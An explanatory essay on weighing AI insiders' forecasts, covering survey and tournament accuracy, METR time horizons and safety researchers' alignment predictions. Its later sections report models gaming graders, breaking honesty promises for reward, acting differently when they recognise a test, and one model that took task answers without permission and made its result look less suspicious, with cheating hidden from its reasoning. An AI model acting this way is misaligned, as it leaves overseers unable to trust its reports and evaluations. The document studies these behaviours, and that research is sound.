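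These disagreements came from different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The worried group started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often wiped out less intelligent ones, as the arrival of humans did to large mammals on most continents. The worried group was also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with many steps, while the sceptics wanted to see dangerous behaviour demonstrated.

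The participants looked for questions whose answers by 2030 would bring their views closer together. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. They expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. Events before 2030 are therefore unlikely to settle the dispute.

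Another informative question for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds. The institute thinks this is mainly because people would take such a change as a sign that their peers had learned something new. This deference is sensible, but it means the 11 opinions on each side are not fully independent.

The groups' estimates were much closer when the question covered the next thousand years and a wider range of disasters, including the death of half the population and widespread misery. The worried group put that risk at 40% and the sceptics put it at 30%. "Sceptic" is also a misleading name for some of them, since one wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

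The debate shows that informed people can understand each other and still disagree by a factor of about 170. The organisers chose the participants for their disagreement, so the debate is not evidence of how common each view is.

### Company staff

Staff of AI companies see unreleased systems, so their opinions might differ from everyone else's for good reason. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compares how 1,334 Anthropic employees and 10,980 US adults answered mostly the same questions in August 2026. The two groups had similar views of what AI could already do, but 91% of the staff and 39% of the public expected it to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. More than half of the staff thought AI would be able to do at least 80% of their present work by then, compared with 5% of American workers.

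In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. The staff seem to differ from the public mainly in how fast they expect AI to improve, and hardly at all in how they think the labour market works.

According to *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the survey, employees from every department took part, so the 91% includes people who don't build models. The employees also work for the same company, talk to one another and share a financial interest in its success, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than 1,334 separate judgments would be. The public's results exclude the 12 to 21% who chose "don't know", depending on the question. Staff could skip questions but had no "don't know" option. When the pollsters repeated the survey with another sample of the public in September,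 the share expecting a Nobel-level discovery rose from 39% to 44%, while most other answers barely changed.

The survey covered AI's abilities, its adoption and its effects on work, not the chance of catastrophe. Coxon and Hubinger have publicly shared their views on that, but people who speak up may be more worried than their colleagues. A senator who wants to know what staff think about extinction should ask for an anonymous poll.

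### How to recognise a considered opinion

The senator can also test individual witnesses. She could ask one for the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100, and later for the chance that people lose control of AI and die out as a result by 2100. The second number should not be higher than the first. She could also ask for the chance of extinction by 2050, which should not exceed the chance by 2100. Surveys usually give different wordings to different people, so they can show that a group's answers are inconsistent but not which individuals have thought the matter through.

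Someone with reasons for an estimate should also be able to say what would change it. The Forecasting Research Institute gives the example of a worried forecaster who puts the risk at 25% and thinks that a certain event has a 20% chance of happening. If it happens, she will lower her estimate to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, she will raise it to 29.7%. Her numbers are consistent because

0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%.

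A witness who says he will be more worried whatever happens has made a mistake, because if every possible result would raise his estimate, he should have raised it already. If no result would change his estimate, the senator has learned that it doesn't depend on any evidence she is likely to see.

Finally, she could ask each witness to explain the best case against his own view, and ask someone who holds the opposing view whether the explanation is right. A machine learning researcher who has never heard of instrumental convergence would probably fail, and so would a safety researcher who couldn't explain why LeCun is unworried. Passing doesn't make a witness correct, since the two groups in the structured debate could both state the opposing case, and at least one of them is badly wrong about the odds.

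One of the sceptics in that debate thought the difference needn't matter, because a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity justified the same policy response as a 25% chance. That holds for precautions with few downsides, but not for one with large downsides, such as a halt to AI development.

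## How well have insiders forecast AI progress?

A witness's considered opinion can still be wrong, so the senator also needs to know how accurate insiders' earlier forecasts were. Nobody can yet score a forecast of catastrophe by 2100, but machine learning researchers, superforecasters and company executives have been predicting for a decade what AI would be able to do by certain dates, and many of those dates have passed.

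### Scoring a forecast

One forecast is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill. If she gives a 70% chance of rain and the day stays dry, she may still have had the odds right. Over many days, we can check whether she is well calibrated, meaning that it rains on about 70% of the days for which she said 70%. But calibration isn't enough to make forecasts useful. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, anyone can be perfectly calibrated by saying 30% every morning, which doesn't help people decide which days to carry an umbrella.

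To get a good Brier score, a forecaster also has to tell the wet days from the dry ones. For each forecast, one takes the gap between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't) and squares it. The score is the average of these squares, so lower is better. Suppose a researcher says that each of ten milestones has a 70% chance of falling to AI this year, and AI reaches seven of them. Each success adds (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 and each failure adds (0 − 0.7)² = 0.49, so her score is

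(7 × 0.09 + 3 × 0.49) / 10 = 0.21.

She would have scored 0.25 if she had answered 50% to every question. She would have scored the same if she had said 90% each time to sound more certain, so exaggerating would have erased her advantage.

Scores also depend on how hard the questions are. Someone who forecasts whether the sun will rise will get a near-perfect score, close to 0, without knowing any astronomy. A fair comparison must therefore be between people who answered the same questions, or between a person and a simple rule, such as assuming that the present trend will continue.

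### The surveys of 2016 and 2022

In 2016 Katja Grace, who later led the 2023 survey of AI authors, asked 352 machine learning researchers when AI would reach 32 milestones, from folding laundry to writing a best-selling novel. The writer Scott Alexander graded their median answers about six years later, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, and was amazed by their accuracy. AI was ahead of the forecast on six milestones and behind it on six others, which suggests no bias in either direction. The researchers had predicted that AI would write a good high-school history essay in 2023, which Alexander judged exactly right. Only one result fell outside the range they were 90% sure of, because AI still hadn't beaten the best human players at the video game Angry Birds.

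An analyst who graded the same survey in February 2023 counted ten milestones as reached, where the researchers had expected nine, and calculated a Brier score of 0.21 (lower is better). Random dates would have scored above 0.3. The score would also have been worse if every milestone had been 1.5 times as far away as the researchers said (0.26), or correspondingly closer (0.29). But the analyst, unlike Alexander, did not think AI could yet write an essay that would earn high marks. Counting that milestone as reached would have raised the score to 0.24, about as bad as answering 50% to everything.

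Grading the survey so early also made its forecasts look more accurate than they were, because a milestone that the researchers had placed decades away counted in their favour if it hadn't happened yet. They expected AI to prove new theorems worthy of the top mathematics journals in 2066, but it was proving theorems of that difficulty by 2026.

Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022 with the same wording and mostly different researchers. By Alexander's count, nine milestones came earlier than the median forecast and none later, and eight of the nine fell outside the range the researchers were 90% sure of. Some had happened before the survey began. For example, a poker program called Pluribus had beaten leading professionals in 2019, but the researchers expected AI to be good enough to win the World Series of Poker in 2027.

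Perhaps the researchers assumed that nobody would ask about something already done, and so read the question as asking for something harder. That can't explain their other answers. ChatGPT came out about three months after the survey closed, and the judges Alexander relied on ruled that it met five more of the milestones, which the researchers had expected to take between four and ten years. They were hardly better at predicting the order in which AI would master tasks. The correlation between the expected and actual order was only 0.1 to 0.2.

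Alexander's explanation is that most of the researchers picked a number of years that sounded reasonable, without consulting a model of AI progress. A researcher who thinks a task is hard but not hopeless might say "about six years" whenever anyone asks, which means 2022 if the question comes in 2016 and 2028 if it comes in 2022. If AI then does the task in 2023, the 2016 answer is off by one year and the 2022 answer by five. The same habit produced both answers, so on this account the first panel was lucky.

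He tested the idea by comparing the two sets of dates. If the researchers had been predicting fixed dates and had learned nothing new, the dates would not have moved between the surveys. If they had always been predicting the same number of years ahead, the dates would have moved by six years. The median shift was three years. Disappointing progress could explain some of that, since robots in 2022 were still bad at laundry. But it can't explain why the researchers' date for a machine winning at poker was eight years after one had already won. Many of them probably didn't follow work outside their own specialty, so a senator shouldn't assume that a researcher who builds vision systems knows what language models can do.

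The 2016 survey had also contained a warning, since its dates for machines doing every task and every occupation were 77 years apart.

### What the tournament's first results showed

Participants in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had months to think and a reason to be careful. By 2025, the outcomes of 38 of its 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that the two groups had assigned to the eventual outcomes of four questions about AI. Three were about benchmarks: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The fourth was about when AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025.

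| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups badly underestimated AI progress. On the olympiad alone, the experts' Brier score would be (1 − 0.086)² = 0.84 and the superforecasters' would be 0.95. These scores are close, but the experts gave each of the four outcomes between two and four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the outcomes were independent, a senator who began by trusting both groups equally could multiply these ratios and favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But the same rapid improvement in language models produced all four, so the true ratio could be as low as 2 or 3 to 1. That is still a reason to prefer AI experts to superforecasters on how fast AI will improve.

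The climate questions weaken that reason. Green hydrogen, made with renewable electricity, cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while experts had predicted $3.50 and superforecasters $4.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median expert had predicted 0.60 million and the median superforecaster 0.32 million. On both AI and climate technology, the experts expected more progress than the superforecasters did. This made their forecasts more accurate on AI, which moved fast, but less accurate on climate, where progress was slower. Two fields are too few to tell whether the experts understood AI better or whether experts are generally optimistic about the technologies they study.

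Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, small enough to be due to chance. All the groups did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who would typically have scored around the 3rd percentile of participants. So being informed or practised at forecasting did help.

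But individual participants failed to beat two rules that require no knowledge of the subject. One assumes that nothing will change, and the other extends the current trend. Many of the questions suited these rules because they were about quantities that change slowly or unlikely events that didn't happen. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that this median beat the assumption of no change, but it did not beat the trend. A senator who wants to know next year's benchmark scores would therefore do better to extend the current trend, or to use the median of many forecasts, than to ask one distinguished researcher.

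AI may also be harder to forecast than most subjects. Alexander cites an analysis of 1,373 yes-or-no questions on Metaculus, a public forecasting site. The site's forecasts beat a simple formula based on past frequencies by 1.25 points on all questions, but by only 0.88 points on the 56 about AI. But the site's AI questions may just be harder than its others.

### The Millennium Prize forecast

Surveys that question different people each time can't show whether anyone has learned from being wrong. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a monthly survey of the same group of more than 300 experts and 60 superforecasters. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that such a panel could distinguish real changes of mind from noise and show which experts respond best to new evidence.

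One of its early questions was about the Millennium Prize problems, seven mathematics problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. Mathematicians had solved only one since the institute announced the prizes in 2000. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that the median expert in August and September 2025 gave AI a 10% chance of solving or substantially helping to solve another by 2027, a 20% chance by 2030 and a 60% chance by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance by 2030 at 50% or more, and another quarter at 10% or less. Superforecasters and the public gave similar answers, so expertise seems to have made little difference on this question.

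AI did it within about a year. In September 2026 OpenAI announced an AI-produced proof, checked with the proof-verification software Lean, that the Navier–Stokes equations for the flow of fluids can break down under a smooth outside force. Quanta Magazine quotes Charles Fefferman, the mathematician who wrote the official description of the problem, as saying he was "thrilled that the problem was solved". The proof relied heavily on a strategy that two mathematicians in Spain had already developed.

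This doesn't yet settle the forecast, because of how the Forecasting Research Institute worded the question. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on the panel, explains in the institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* that a problem counts as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute says so. Clay's *Millennium Prize Rules* require that mathematicians have generally accepted the solution and that at least two years have passed since its publication. A proof announced in September 2026 can't qualify before the autumn of 2028, so the answer for 2027 will be no, and a forecast of 10% will get an excellent Brier score of 0.01. If the question had been whether AI would produce a solution by 2027, the same forecast would have scored 0.81.

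Mayland had read the rule and so gave only a 2% chance for 2027. The experts' median of 10% suggests that many of them hadn't noticed the rule or had ignored it. If so, their answer was closer to an estimate of what AI could do, and that estimate was much too low. Even the forecast for 2030 could resolve as a no. The one earlier solution won the prize more than seven years after it was published, and TVP World's *OpenAI claims AI solved a Millennium Prize math problem* reports that OpenAI doesn't intend to seek the money.

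The experts' reasons are more informative than their numbers. Some gave low probabilities because of the two-year rule, and their reasoning still holds. Others thought that the problems needed deep new concepts that systems like today's could not produce, and one wrote that present AI seemed unable to do this sort of creative mathematics at all. The median combined both kinds of forecast, so a senator who adopted it would have relied partly on the second group's mistake about AI.

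Before the panel answered, two well-placed people had publicly contradicted each other. Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, said in January 2025 that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems, perhaps within a year and a half. Press reports later identified it as Navier–Stokes. In June the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute said that AI was very far from contributing anything serious on any of them. Hassabis was right about which problem would be solved and wrong about the date by only about two months, although a rival company solved it first. Panel members who gave high probabilities often cited his statement, while those who gave low ones mostly ignored it or dismissed it as corporate talk. Mayland called it the biggest influence on his forecast of 40% by 2030, but he first had to decide whether Hassabis was being serious.

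Forecasters on Metaculus were no better. Before the proof, 17 of them had answered *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) with a median of December 2035. Their question was stricter, since it required the AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the result.

### How long a task AI can finish

METR, which tests AI models, publishes a measure that gives forecasters a clearer target. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR times skilled people on more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and then measures how a model's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The model's 80% time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, at which it should succeed 80% of the time. The model usually finishes much faster than a person, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that it works for two hours.

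In April and May 2026 the panel forecast the longest 80% time horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year. The longest measured before then was 1.5 hours. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert predicted 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. On May 8, with the survey still open, METR measured 3.1 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Most of the predicted increase had therefore occurred with more than seven months of the year left.

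The panel's answers almost exactly matched the historical trend, in which time horizons doubled about every 210 days. At that rate, 1.5 hours in late April would grow to 3.5 hours by December 31. But in 2025 the pace had already quickened to a doubling about every 135 days, which would have given 5.6 hours, so the accuracy of the extrapolation depended on which period it was based on.

Even if growth returned to the slow historical rate after May 8, the horizon would reach about 6.8 hours by the end of 2026, twice the forecast, and eight hours early in 2027. The median expert didn't expect AI to reach eight hours until 2030, and the median superforecaster said 2028. Later evidence also suggests that progress is faster than forecast. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were also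 getting harder to measure.

Time horizons are hard to measure, which limits what we can learn from a forecast of them. METR warns that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis, found that the doubling time hardly changes under different assumptions, but that the horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Task length is also an uneven measure of difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) calculates that tasks taking people two minutes and tasks taking them 30 are almost equally hard for AI, so going from three minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. The panel did underestimate METR's number, but nobody can say precisely how much ability that number represents.

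People who study this measure professionally also underestimated progress. On January 14, 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted how long the tasks that AI could complete half the time would be by the end of the year. The best model at the time could manage tasks of about five hours. Her median forecast was 24 hours, and she gave only a 20% chance to anything above about 40. In February, METR estimated about 12 hours for a new model, with an uncertainty range of 5 to 66 hours. In March, Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her forecast already felt much too conservative, and she raised her guess to more than 100 hours. She also doubted that METR could build tasks long enough to check it.

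Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, the panel's experts and superforecasters both raised their estimates of how much AI will affect society by 2040, and the superforecasters raised theirs by about twice as much. It is sensible to learn from surprises, and after so many in the same direction, insiders who predict scores on AI tests should probably all predict higher scores than feel right to them.

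### When insiders expected too much

Bold forecasts have also been wrong. Early in 2025, Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, saw reasonably strong arguments that progress would become very fast that year. If they had been right, AI might have been completing eight-hour tasks half the time by August. OpenAI's new GPT-5 managed tasks of 2 hours and 17 minutes at that success rate. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) concluded that progress had been somewhat, but not much, faster than before.

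*AI 2027*, a widely read scenario from spring 2025 in which AI progress accelerates sharply, also predicted progress too early. Commenters on *tdko's Shortform* (2025) pointed out that one of its projections put the 80% time horizon at four hours by the end of 2025. GPT-5's was 25 minutes in August 2025, and the record was 1.5 hours in April 2026 before jumping to more than three hours in May. The projection was off by months, a much smaller error than in many of the survey forecasts, which were off by years or decades.

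Insiders have been less accurate in predicting what happens when people use AI. In the first half of 2025, METR ran a randomised trial in which 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks on software projects they knew well. METR randomly assigned whether they could use AI for each task. Machine learning experts had predicted that AI would cut the time needed by 38%, and economists had predicted 39%. The programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI, but estimated afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster.

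The trial was small and tested the tools of early 2025. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes new data on how AI accelerates software developers. The experts may therefore have been right that AI would speed developers up, but too early. It is still troubling that participants misjudged the effect AI was having on their own work by almost 40 percentage points. Company staff who tell a senator how much AI is speeding them up could likewise be overestimating or underestimating the effect.

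Even with inside access to a company, it can be hard to tell how much AI is speeding up its research. METR was given unusual access by Anthropic for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations remained significantly uncertain. Anthropic then redacted most of what METR had found most informative, so outsiders can read METR's overall conclusions but can't check them.

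In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. The website *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026), which scores prominent predictions, marks this as a miss. Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude had written more than 90% of the company's code contributions that September. So his forecast came true at his own company no more than a year late, though a company that sells AI to programmers isn't typical. The share of code written by AI is also a poor measure of how much more programmers get done, since AI could write nearly all of it while people spend their time checking it.

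The same website had judged five predictions by September 2026 and counted only one as correct, that AI would win olympiad gold. Besides Amodei's, the misses were Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, a prediction by OpenAI's Sam Altman that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025, and Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists because AI would make them obsolete by about 2021. A list of the most publicized predictions will contain a disproportionate number of failures, so this one doesn't measure how often these men are right or show that they forecast worse than less outspoken colleagues.

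Still, the errors follow a rough pattern. Insiders have mostly underestimated how soon AI would pass a well-defined test and overestimated how soon it would change ordinary work. Hinton knew better than almost anyone how well neural networks could learn to read scans, but he didn't know hospitals nearly as well, and reading scans is only part of a radiologist's job. Mayland compares AI to a battery that charges quickly and discharges slowly. He expects driverless cars to provide 2.2% of American ride-hailing trips in 2027, while the median expert expects 7.3%, because he gives more weight to regulation and other practical obstacles. The result will be known soon, and it will be a fair test of whether a generalist can correct the experts' optimism.

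### From test scores to the odds of catastrophe

The senator mainly wants to use forecasts of test scores to decide whose opinion on catastrophe to trust. This works only if people who are better at forecasting test scores are also better at judging the risk of catastrophe.

The organisers of the 2022 tournament divided the participants into four groups by their accuracy on the questions whose answers were already known, and compared the groups' estimates of the risks by 2100. The most accurate participants were about as worried as the least accurate. All the correlations between accuracy and beliefs about long-run risk were close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

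The test was weak, because 38 questions leave a lot to luck and most of them weren't about AI. The result therefore doesn't show that the worried and the unworried are equally likely to be right. If skill accounted for a quarter of the variation in scores and luck for the rest, a true correlation of 0.3 between skill and belief about risk would show up as only 0.15. With 169 participants, the organisers had only about an even chance of telling that from zero. The result does rule out a strong link, so nobody can defend a high or a low estimate of the danger by saying that the best short-range forecasters share it.

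A larger set of questions about AI's abilities might not help much either. The two sides in the institute's 2023 debate already agreed that AI would probably outperform people at nearly all mental work by 2100, but they disagreed about what would follow. An accurate forecast of benchmark scores fits both views, because it is not evidence about whether a very capable system would turn against people or whether people could stop it.

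The missed benchmarks do bear on one part of the disagreement. The superforecasters' estimate of extinction risk more than quadrupled when they assumed that advanced AI would arrive by 2070. If progress has persuaded them that it will, then by their own reasoning they should raise their estimate from 0.38% to at least 1.5%, which is still about half the AI experts' 3%.

The transfer problem now arises with AI forecasters too. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI systems equal or beat the best human forecasters on traditional questions, such as who will win an election. He wants to know how their skill declines on other kinds of question, such as what would happen if a certain party won. Researchers could measure this decline because AI systems can answer thousands of questions of each kind, which no human panel has time to do, but they would still have no catastrophes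 to test the systems on.

The next large group of tournament questions comes due in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote an influential book on superintelligence, will have said by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%. If it happens, a senator who began by trusting the two groups equally should be 90% confident that the experts' view was better. If it doesn't, her confidence in the experts should fall only slightly, from 50% to 48%, because both groups expected that result.

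Other questions ask about AI's effects on society, including the share of people in rich countries who work or seek work, and the share of the American economy that comes from software and information services. These questions are closer to the two sides' disagreement, since the sceptics expect the world to change slowly even after AI becomes capable. They also test foresight over eight years instead of three. The institute plans to check whether people who forecast well over the longer period view long-run risk differently from everyone else. If they do, the senator will have her first evidence from track records about whose estimate to prefer, although skill at forecasting 2030 may not extend to 2100.

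## How well have insiders predicted alignment problems?

Someone who correctly forecasts that AI will win a mathematics medal may have no idea whether the winning system will do what its developers intend. The senator therefore also needs to check how well insiders predicted problems with the aims and honesty of AI systems. Safety researchers foresaw several kinds of misbehaviour that companies now find in their own models. But the best-known safety theorist also made some bad forecasts, and the sceptics made forecasts that should be checked too.

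### Why these predictions are hard to grade

Predictions about alignment rarely come with a number or a date, unlike forecasts of test scores. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro wrote that an advanced AI "will resist being turned off", copy itself onto other machines and acquire resources regardless of anyone's safety. Richard Loosemore's *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation* quotes this as an example of a categorical statement about systems that nobody knows how to build. Omohundro gave no date, and he made an exception for developers who take "special precautions" without saying what those are. This makes his prediction hard to refute, because if an AI doesn't resist being turned off, his defenders can say that its developers took precautions.

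People can also make a warning false by heeding it. Suppose a researcher warns that a new training method will make models deceive their users, and the company changes the method. Nobody will see the deception, and a careless grader will count the warning as a miss.

Other factors make the record look better than it is. Safety researchers test for the failures they expect, so they are more likely to find those than failures nobody thought of. Someone who has warned of 20 problems can point to the three that appeared, and few listeners will remember the other 17. Many of the theories concern systems far more capable than people, so a failure in a current model is only indirect evidence for them, and good behaviour is hardly evidence against them.

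### Warnings that came true in some form

In its 2017 technical agenda, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, warned that a superintelligent system "may find clever, unintended ways to achieve the specific goals" it is given. It gave the example of a system that tries to cure cancer by kidnapping test subjects. The failures seen so far are much milder, but they appeared in systems far short of superintelligence, such as the Claude model that gamed the test cases for its code.

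The best evidence that this goes beyond isolated cheating comes from a joint experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deception. During reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores a model's work. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intend, a model that tries to follow their intentions will behave the same as one that tries to please the grader. To tell them apart, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) trained two copies of the same model on invented documents. One copy's documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other's said the reverse. Each copy then faced a task that it could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest.

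The experiment used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training. The early version broke its promise 40% of the time when the documents said the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 24% of the time when they said it rewarded honesty. The late version did so 87% and 9% of the time, respectively. The effect of the grader's supposed preferences therefore grew from 16 percentage points to 78.

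In a separate set of 14 coding tests, the model also sided with the grader more as training went on. When the documents described a conflict between two other parties, such as users and developers, its behaviour changed little. This suggests the training made the model more responsive to graders in particular. The trend was stronger in some tests than others, and the results don't show how a released model would behave after safety training.

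The warning that systems might behave differently when tested is also fairly old. In 2019 Hubinger and colleagues described "deceptive alignment", in which a model behaves well during training and testing, then pursues something else once it is in use. Language models at the time gave no sign of recognising tests. Højmark and colleagues show examples in which recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, recognised a choice between a grader and a user as a test and chose what they thought the testers wanted to see. The researchers picked these examples by hand, so the examples don't show how often this happens.

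Observers have seen only part of what the 2019 theory describes. A deceptively aligned model would seek its grader's approval to protect some other aim, for instance by avoiding changes that would remove that aim. But a model might also seek approval as an end in itself. Højmark and colleagues say their measure can't distinguish these motives, so their results support the general warning about graders more than the specific fear of a hidden plan.

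Models also misreport what they have done. Højmark and colleagues cite a case, documented by Anthropic, in which a Claude Mythos model obtained a task's answers without permission and then made its result look less suspicious. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a broader pattern in a small training run that was not part of any product and that put pressure on what the model wrote in its reasoning. According to an extract that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, signs of cheating in the model's solutions rose by 26% during the run, while the words it used to discuss cheating became 61% less frequent. The share of cheats it failed to mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

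A developer who relied on the model's own account could have thought that cheating was falling. If cheating rose in line with the signs of it, there were 126 cheats at the end for every 100 at the start, but the number mentioned in the model's account would have fallen from about 89 to 80. This is close to what Bengio warned of in September 2026, although the run was small and researchers already knew of the danger.

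Some of the evidence is reassuring. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that Google's new model did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to elicit sabotage, though in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading. A prediction that every model this capable would resist oversight would have been wrong.

### Who else would have expected this?

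A correct prediction is a reason to prefer safety researchers' views only if people with other views would have been less likely to make it. Ordinary machine learning researchers had long known that systems learn shortcuts. In one well-known case from 2018, a program that seemed to detect pneumonia had partly learned to recognise which hospital took the X-ray. In another, a game-playing system rewarded for collecting a coin learned to run to the right, because the coin had always been there. People could therefore expect language models to take shortcuts too without having a theory of superintelligence.

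Suppose the senator is 30% confident in the worrying theory that training tends to give capable systems aims that conflict with people's. She is 70% confident in the duller theory that models pick up shortcuts which engineers can fix. She thinks that models would game their training with 90% probability if the first theory is true and 75% if the second is. The likelihood ratio is

0.90 / 0.75 = 1.2,

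which changes her odds from 3 to 7 into 3.6 to 7, and her confidence in the worrying theory from 30% to 34%. So the most famous success of the safety researchers should hardly move her.

The o3 result is more informative, because fewer people would have expected a model to increasingly follow its grader over its own developers. If she thinks this result was 60% likely under the worrying theory and 30% likely under the duller one, the ratio is 2, and her confidence rises from 30% to 46%. She shouldn't multiply the two ratios, since a model that increasingly follows its grader will usually also game its training.

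Safety researchers deserve the most credit for warning that models might behave differently when tested, because they said so before any model could have confirmed it. But sceptics who think language models only imitate text could also explain this behaviour afterwards, since a test often looks like a test. The prediction would have been more impressive if sceptics had said in 2019 that models would never behave this way, because the two sides would then have made opposing predictions.

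### Yudkowsky's record

In 2022 Garfinkel argued, based on six examples, that people shouldn't give Yudkowsky's estimates special weight. In 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology powerful enough to destroy the planet and guessed that it would arrive "no later than 2010". He thought humanity's best hope was to build superintelligence first. In 2001 his institute planned to build an AI with the help of a new programming language, Flare, and expected the AI to "reach transhumanity sometime between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010". Neither the nanotechnology nor the AI arrived by the predicted date.

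The third example comes from Yudkowsky's 2008 debate with Robin Hanson. Yudkowsky imagined a small team finding some deep insights and using them to build "a brain in a box in a basement", which would improve its own code until it was powerful enough to transform the world. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky (2008) wrote that intelligence is mostly a matter of architecture, and architecture mostly a matter of deep insights. AI progress since then has depended on enormous amounts of computing power and data, which fits Hanson's side better. But Hanson had praised Cyc, a project to write common sense into a computer by hand, and that now looks like a dead end.

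Garfinkel's other three examples aren't forecasts that events have settled. He thinks Yudkowsky was too confident in putting the chance of doom at around 50% in the early 2010s, because his arguments depended on a very sudden jump in AI's abilities. He also thinks Yudkowsky relied too heavily in 2016 on a mathematical argument about how consistent decision-makers behave. In the sixth example, he complains that Yudkowsky hasn't publicly taken account of his mistakes. People who share Yudkowsky's views reject most of this, and some still expect a sudden jump.

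Garfinkel called his own examples "cherry-picked" and said that a fuller review would reflect better on Yudkowsky. One defender replied that anyone could compile a worse list for every leading figure in effective altruism by going back far enough. Yudkowsky asks readers on his website to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person, and the 2001 forecast came with the caveat that it was "only a guess". Another participant answered that disavowing a prediction doesn't remove it from the record. Garfinkel stood by the nanotechnology example because he thought it very unusual for someone so young to conclude that a new technology would probably kill everyone within about a decade, and then to devote years of work to preventing it.

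The defender makes a good point about selection. If almost any prolific thinker has made a few embarrassing predictions, finding some of Yudkowsky's is almost no evidence that he is a worse forecaster than others. A fair comparison would first set a rule for which predictions to grade, such as every dated forecast in a fixed set of writings, and then apply it to both him and his critics.

The list is also a poor test of Yudkowsky's understanding of alignment, because the two clear misses are about when technologies would arrive and the 2008 prediction is about how people would build AI. These are good reasons to distrust his dates and to lower his confidence, but none of them shows that he was wrong about how hard it is to control a superintelligence.

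The 2008 prediction bears indirectly on alignment. If AI had gone from harmless to all-powerful in a basement, researchers would have had almost no chance to study alignment failures in weaker systems. Instead, they have had years to experiment on increasingly capable models. Yudkowsky can still argue that lessons from these models won't carry over to superintelligence, but that is a different argument from the one about a sudden jump.

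### Was understanding human values the hard part?

A more direct dispute about alignment concerns the old fear that AI would carry out people's instructions in ways they never wanted. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), Yudkowsky imagined asking a wish-granting machine to get your mother out of a burning building, and the machine throws her out. In a 2017 talk, Soares used the scene from *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse orders a magic broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room, and said that "as fictional depictions of AI go, this is pretty realistic."

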